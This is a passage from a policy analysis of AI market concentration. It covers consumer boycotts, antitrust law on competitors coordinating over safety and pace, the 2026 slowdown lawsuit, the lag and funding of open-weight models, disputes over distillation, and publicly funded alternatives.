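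The boycott affected OpenAI's behaviour. Altman admitted that the company "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said it would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He also urged the government to reverse its decision against Anthropic. That is a good result for a few days of protest, but it depended on users being able to switch to another provider. If OpenAI had been the only provider, users could have boycotted it only by giving up frontier AI.

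### Why a boycott over conduct can help the next leader

People who boycott a company over its conduct tend to move to whichever competitor they admire. During the two days in which Claude's US downloads doubled, Gemini's rose by 9%. Whether such a move makes the market more or less concentrated depends on the sizes of the two companies. If x percentage points of the market move from a company with share a to one with share b, the HHI changes by

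(a − x)² + (b + x)² − a² − b² = 2x(b − a + x)

so it falls only if the company losing customers is larger than the other by more than x. The table shows what happens when five points move. It uses Apptopia's share for ChatGPT, an assumed 3% for Claude's consumer app, and Menlo Ventures' 2026 shares of business API spending.

| Market | Customers leave | They join | Change in HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
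| Consumer apps | OpenAI (45.3%) | Anthropic (3%) | −373 |
| Business APIs | OpenAI (31%) | Anthropic (55%) | +290 |
| Business APIs | Anthropic (55%) | Google (9%) | −410 |

Switching from OpenAI to Anthropic therefore makes the consumer market less concentrated but the business market more so. By September, Anthropic, which QuitGPT's supporters had favoured, was ahead in business sales and had led the capability rankings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described it as winning the AI race and argued against trusting its chief executive with so much power. The boycott probably contributed little to Anthropic's rise, but someone who joined it to limit the power of AI companies might now want to reconsider their choice.

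A campaign for diversity would have to target the provider with the largest market share, as Ethereum's campaigners did with Geth. After the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, Canada's prime minister made a similar case for diversifying, but he was addressing countries rather than consumers.

Such a campaign would struggle to attract the attention that QuitGPT did, because "this company has 55% of the market" is a weaker slogan than "this company is helping to build killer robots", and because the target would keep changing. Apptopia found that one in five AI users already had more than one app, so many people might comply without being asked. But most consumers pay nothing, and every free request uses computing power that the provider must pay for. Unless the provider shows free users advertisements or persuades some to subscribe, an influx of them could worsen a struggling provider's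 finances.

Employees have also supported competitors. More than 30 people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Google scientist Jeff Dean, backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Rivals Unite*. They warned that blacklisting the company could harm innovation and discourage debate about AI's risks. Their support is closer to a norm in favour of several providers, because they were defending a competitor's right to stay in the market. It may somewhat influence their managers, who would find such researchers hard to replace. But employees who own shares in their company have little reason to campaign for its rivals' sales, and supporting a rival in court doesn't fund the training of its next model.

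### What competition law allows

Companies can make firmer commitments than users or employees can, but an agreement between companies may be illegal even if its aim is admirable. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, and some group boycotts. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

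An agreement between competitors can break US antitrust law even if its stated purpose is safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from competing on price and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to weigh public safety against the loss of competition.

Cooperation on safety research is easier to defend, since companies can test models together and still compete to sell them. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny could still deter companies from testing jointly, sharing information and pooling resources, even when the benefits are clear. One suggestion, published on the legal site Lawfare, is that Congress could copy an existing exemption that lets companies share information about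 cyberattacks. The antitrust agencies could also announce that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

European law draws similar lines. Article 101 of the EU treaty mentions agreements that limit technical development, and in 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for such an agreement. Together with Daimler, they had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. The Commission's 2023 guidelines are more lenient on technical standards if anyone can take part in setting them, the process is transparent and nobody has to adopt the result. They also accept most joint purchasing by groups with no more than 15% of the markets in which they buy and sell.

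Companies in Europe can no longer get advance permission for a particular agreement, because the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The European Commission has since offered some extra reassurance for competitors' sustainability standards, but nothing equivalent for AI safety.

### The slowdown lawsuit

The legal limits on coordination became a practical problem in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted competitors to discuss how to do this, and asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Altman later wrote that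 OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation to begin. His policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued all four companies in California. They argue that an agreement to improve products more slowly reduces the value of what they pay for (Associated Press, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports. The subscribers treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that he knew the plan was legally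 risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as a sign of intent.

They also cite a July statement signed by senior employees of several AI companies, who wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, adds that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, only to the companies agreeing to do it together.

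The plaintiffs' hardest task may be proving that an agreement exists. Competitors who independently make the same choice don't violate the Sherman Act, and Musk's post that "Dario is right" is not a promise to delay a model. Altman's clearest commitment was to match Anthropic in giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Either company could do that alone, and it doesn't limit what they sell. But if the plaintiffs can show that the companies committed to a common pace, their case will be much stronger, because such a commitment closely resembles an agreement to limit output.

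### The argument over a waiver

Officials reacted badly to the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for one while also lobbying for new regulations. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion. The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it "a ruse". The critics' concern is relevant here because leading companies could write safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

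Amodei described the exemption as narrow, while Law360 reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad one covering a coordinated slowdown. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff would protect only AI companies that share information about threats. It would not help companies that want to agree on when to release their models.

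In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. One recommended working through a standards organisation. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. At least one was open to an exemption, and one cited the engineers' case as a reason agencies may not be able to trade competition for safety at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers anonymously without a count, so they are better read as a range of expert opinion than as a poll.

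Guidance could come fairly soon, since the agencies are already considering replacements for the guidelines they withdrew. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to cover AI safety and security. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks companies already have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. He and Altman are probably right about sharing test results, but Amodei's request makes more sense for conversations about pace.

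An agreement to slow development could do more than any boycott to keep several providers in business. The free-entry formula estimates the number of providers a market can support as √(S/F), where S is total sales and F is each provider's fixed costs. A market with sales of $200 billion has room for two providers with fixed costs of $25 billion each. If they agreed to halve those costs by cutting research and training budgets, there would be room for four. Being six months behind would also matter less to a follower if everyone moved more slowly. But the agreement would work by suppressing the rivalry that makes several providers worth having, and leaders could use it to protect their lead.

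### Which agreements for diversity would be lawful?

Most ways of coordinating for diversity are less risky than coordinating a slowdown. The table gives the likely position in the United States and the EU, though the details of a real agreement could change it.

| Kind of coordination | Example | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer campaign | Subscribers urge one another to try the second-largest provider | Lawful |
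| Independent choice | A hospital decides by itself to pay two providers, knowing that others do | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Standard setting | An open group designs a common format for exporting an agent's memory | Usually lawful if using it is optional |
| Safety research | Two providers test each other's models and publish the results | Usually lawful if they don't discuss prices or release dates |
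| Joint purchasing | Twenty hospitals negotiate one contract with a second provider | Usually lawful if they buy a small share of the market |
| Buyers' boycott | The largest software companies agree to stop buying from the leader | Risky, and sometimes illegal |
| Dividing the market | Anthropic agrees to sell only to businesses and OpenAI only to consumers | Illegal |
| Limiting output | Providers agree to cap training budgets or delay new models | Probably illegal without an exemption |

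Whether a boycott is legal depends partly on who takes part and why. The US Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment protected civil rights campaigners who boycotted white-owned shops in Mississippi. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. QuitGPT resembles the Mississippi boycott because its supporters had a political aim and were not selling anything. Large companies that stopped buying from a leading AI provider to get better prices would be more like the Washington lawyers.

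A promise to buy from the second provider is safer than a promise not to buy from the first. The conditional pledge, in which each buyer joins only if enough others do, could take this form. It would be safer still if buyers remained free to use the first provider too, and if a neutral organisation collected the pledges so that competing buyers didn't learn one another's budgets.

Size is a harder problem for joint purchasing. Suppose a group accounts for 15% of business spending on AI, the largest share readily accepted under the EU guidelines. Menlo estimates that businesses spend $177 billion a year, so the group would spend about $27 billion. If all of it went to one provider with a 50% margin, that margin would cover roughly half of a $25 billion research budget. A larger group isn't automatically illegal, but its members would have to show that the benefits outweigh the harm to competition.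 Several smaller groups could independently choose the same provider, but if they agreed to do so, regulators would probably treat them as one group.

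## Are open-weight and public models a dependable fallback?

Open-weight models are a dependable fallback for work that the best models could already do three to six months ago, because nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Future open-weight models are much less dependable. Developers can stop releasing them, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and companies can use them without paying the developer. Governments could fund an alternative, but public projects have spent very little compared with a single frontier provider.

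### What a downloaded model protects against

When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers lost it immediately because they had no copy of its weights, the billions of numbers a developer sets through training. If the weights had been public, the US government could have banned their use, but it couldn't have deleted every copy. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that open weights should appeal to governments too, since a supplier can't cut them off by changing its terms.

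A business can also pay a hosting company to run the model. Several hosts can offer the same model, so a customer whose host fails can move to another without changing models. In the earlier example of an insurer changing providers, work on prompts and evaluation took 20 of the 56 weeks. Switching only the host avoids most of that work, though some hosts compress models to save money, which can change the answers.

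Running a large model in-house is harder. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes. An H100 chip holds 80, so a company needs at least 14 chips to load the model. Smaller models are less capable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best model for a single server scores ten points below the top of Artificial Analysis's index, and the best for a single chip scores 23 below. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the most common complaint was the cost of infrastructure. A company that wants an open model as an emergency fallback should therefore arrange hosting in advance.

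### How far behind are open models?

The most recent measurement is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures an open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on a composite index from Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Ergo, with 323 points, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

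Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists similar estimates based on its own index, and a separate one for cybersecurity. Mozilla used METR's data on the length of tasks AI can complete.

| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
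| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 3 months (6 for the best US model) |

The general lag has barely changed since 2025. Raschka's lower figure isn't good evidence that open models are catching up, because he looks at a single day and uses a different index from Epoch AI, which averages over several months.

These figures may understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen, so private tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle a customer's own work.

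The lag also grows by one day each day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. If all open releases stopped, today's open models would keep working, but at the recent pace they would fall about 14 more points behind on Epoch AI's index every year.

### Why usage doesn't pay for the next model

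Menlo Ventures estimates that open models accounted for 19% of business AI usage in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both percentages cover the same market, businesses paid about 5.6 times as much per unit of usage for closed models as for open ones: (96/81) / (4/19) ≈ 5.6.

Other measures of usage vary widely. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models on the routing service OpenRouter in August were open, seven of them Chinese. But Ramp found that only 6.4% of its customers that buy AI use routing platforms, which it treats as a proxy for using open models. Ramp thinks the true share is lower because those platforms also sell closed models. But it could be higher, since a company can run an open model on ordinary cloud servers without paying a routing platform.

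Airbnb's support assistant, which handles roughly 80,000 interactions a day, uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models running on US hosts. Yet neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The hosts earn money from running Qwen, but Alibaba gets no direct income from Airbnb's usage to fund training the next version.

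Even if Menlo's 4% applied to all $177 billion of business AI spending, it would come to about $7 billion. If the developers received all of that and kept half after paying to serve customers, they would have $3.5 billion between them for research. That is 14% of the $25 billion that OpenAI seems likely to spend on compute for research and training in 2026.

Developers of open models therefore need other sources of funding. Alibaba has its cloud and shopping businesses. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that leading Chinese developers run at a heavy loss, with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing power. Some have begun to charge more. New licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and DeepSeek raised its price for output at least 2.3-fold in August. Customers won't like this, but a developer with paying customers is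 more likely to produce another model than a developer that depends on subsidies.

### Who decides whether there is another release?

Companies can change their minds about openness from one model to the next. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but released Muse Spark in April 2026 only through an API. By October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed Muse among the open-weight families, so Meta seems to have changed course again. Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models but kept those of Qwen3-Max private.

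A company that sells a frontier model has a commercial reason to give away only weaker ones. In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5. Epoch AI rates gpt-oss-120b nine points below GPT-5, a gap equivalent to more than half a year of progress.

Governments can also interrupt the supply. The House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. In November, the United States announced further limits on chip sales to China, which could make those models harder to train. Either government might decide that some models are too dangerous to release. Epoch AI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. A developer can't recall a dangerous open model because users have their own copies,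 which is also why it can't cut off its customers.

### The dispute over distillation

Chinese open models might also depend on access to American closed ones through distillation, in which a developer puts difficult questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model on the good answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes how researchers in Shanghai used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help build 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Distillation is legal and common, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models.

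In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens extracted since late 2024, partly through resellers that hide the buyer's location. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. They also consider DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data.

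Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the original R1 and V3 came out. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but then the advisory's dates would be wrong.

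China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that American companies distil Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports one case, in which the US company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. Moonshot's open release made that legal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have prohibited doing the same with their models.

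It is unclear whether Chinese models would keep pace without American ones to learn from. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. Spending figures give the official's view some support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so something must be compensating for the difference.

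But distillation may do less than the agencies think. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, explains that developers mostly use distilled data to give a model a good start, and that the big improvements then come from reinforcement learning. The timeline of Kimi K3 is consistent with this. The advisory says Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5. Customers could use Fable 5 for only three days before the June shutdown. It returned on 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 later that month. Moonshot had at most about five weeks of access, which is enough to improve the last stages of training but probably not to build the whole model.

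Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that open models can also act as teachers. A student can learn a lot from a teacher that is three months behind, but not what only the newest closed models can do. Losing access to those closed models would probably make Chinese models more expensive and increase their lag without ending their development. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out two months after the advisory, was 64 days behind the frontier at release, compared with 95 days for K3. This is weak evidence of resilience because Moonshot could have collected the data before the advisory.

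### What a ban on Chinese models would leave

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists these among twelve recommendations, which also include building an American open-weight alternative. The recommendations aren't law, but the Department of Homeland Security had already banned DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies in October, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

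The chairs compare Chinese AI to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They argue that models are harder to trace, because companies can modify and rename them and build them into other products. They also warn that a model's behaviour may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. This is a good reason to avoid Chinese models in sensitive work. But a model running on an American host can keep working without its developer, so the comparison gives less reason to worry about being cut off.

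For a contractor, the ban would increase the lag of the best available open model from 93 days to 177 and remove seven of the eight open models in OpenRouter's August top ten. Companies working for the Pentagon, which already excludes Anthropic, would be worse off. They would have three frontier or near-frontier providers (OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI) and only non-Chinese open models as a fallback. As with the ban on Claude, contractors might drop Chinese models from their other work too.

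The committees concluded that the United States has no open alternative with competitive price and performance. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, which helps, but a supply that depends on one company's decision isn't secure. The analyst Ben Thompson has suggested a law that would stop American AI companies from forbidding distillation, at least by other US companies (quoted in Willison, 2026). The law would probably improve American open models, but it would also make it harder for OpenAI and Anthropic to recover the cost of the models that the open ones learn from.

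### Can governments pay for an alternative?

Switzerland has gone further than most countries. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model with up to 70 billion parameters. They published its weights, training data and code, so others can reproduce the model as well as run it. Apertus works in many languages and is useful for research, but it was never close to the frontier.

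A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. Apertus trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it needed

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H100, that much compute would cost about $13 million. Epoch AI gives a lower compute figure, 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so the size of the final training run can't explain why Apertus was weaker. DeepSeek probably gained more from earlier experiments, better data and reinforcement learning, so a public project would need to pay for years of research as well as time on a supercomputer.

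The next table shows how long OpenAI would take to spend what various public projects cost, given its planned compute budget of $50 billion for 2026. It includes CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, because people often propose it as a model for developing AI jointly.

| Project | Approximate cost | Equivalent time at OpenAI's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, final training run | $13 million | 2.3 hours |
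| Grant from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for open models at the non-profit Ai2 | $152 million over five years | 27 hours |
| CERN, whole budget | $1.5 billion a year | 11 days |
| Seven planned EU "gigafactories" | €30 billion in total | About 8 months |

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, like OpenAI, was spending heavily on compute, at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. The EU's gigafactories, which are large computing centres, are the only project in the table on a similar scale, but their cost will be spread over several years and seven sites, and many users will share them. Somebody would also have to fund a team to train a frontier model there.

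Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that neither open weights nor public computing power is enough without the other. Open weights alone leave control with whoever owns the chips, while a public computing centre that offers only closed models makes its managers the new gatekeepers. He also warns that national programmes tend to favour a few domestic companies. Among other solutions, he proposes a publicly funded cooperative that must provide access to open-weight models.

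Several countries together could afford a fallback more easily than a frontier model. By the earlier estimate for fast followers, a developer that stays a year behind and can use the leader's published techniques needs about 12% of the leader's budget. If the leader spends $25 billion a year on research and training, that is $3 billion a year, or $300 million each for ten countries. If they had to rediscover the techniques, the total would be closer to $8 billion a year. Either cost would rise with the leader's budget. The resulting model would also be well behind what Moonshot currently gives away, so its main advantage would be that neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could discontinue it.
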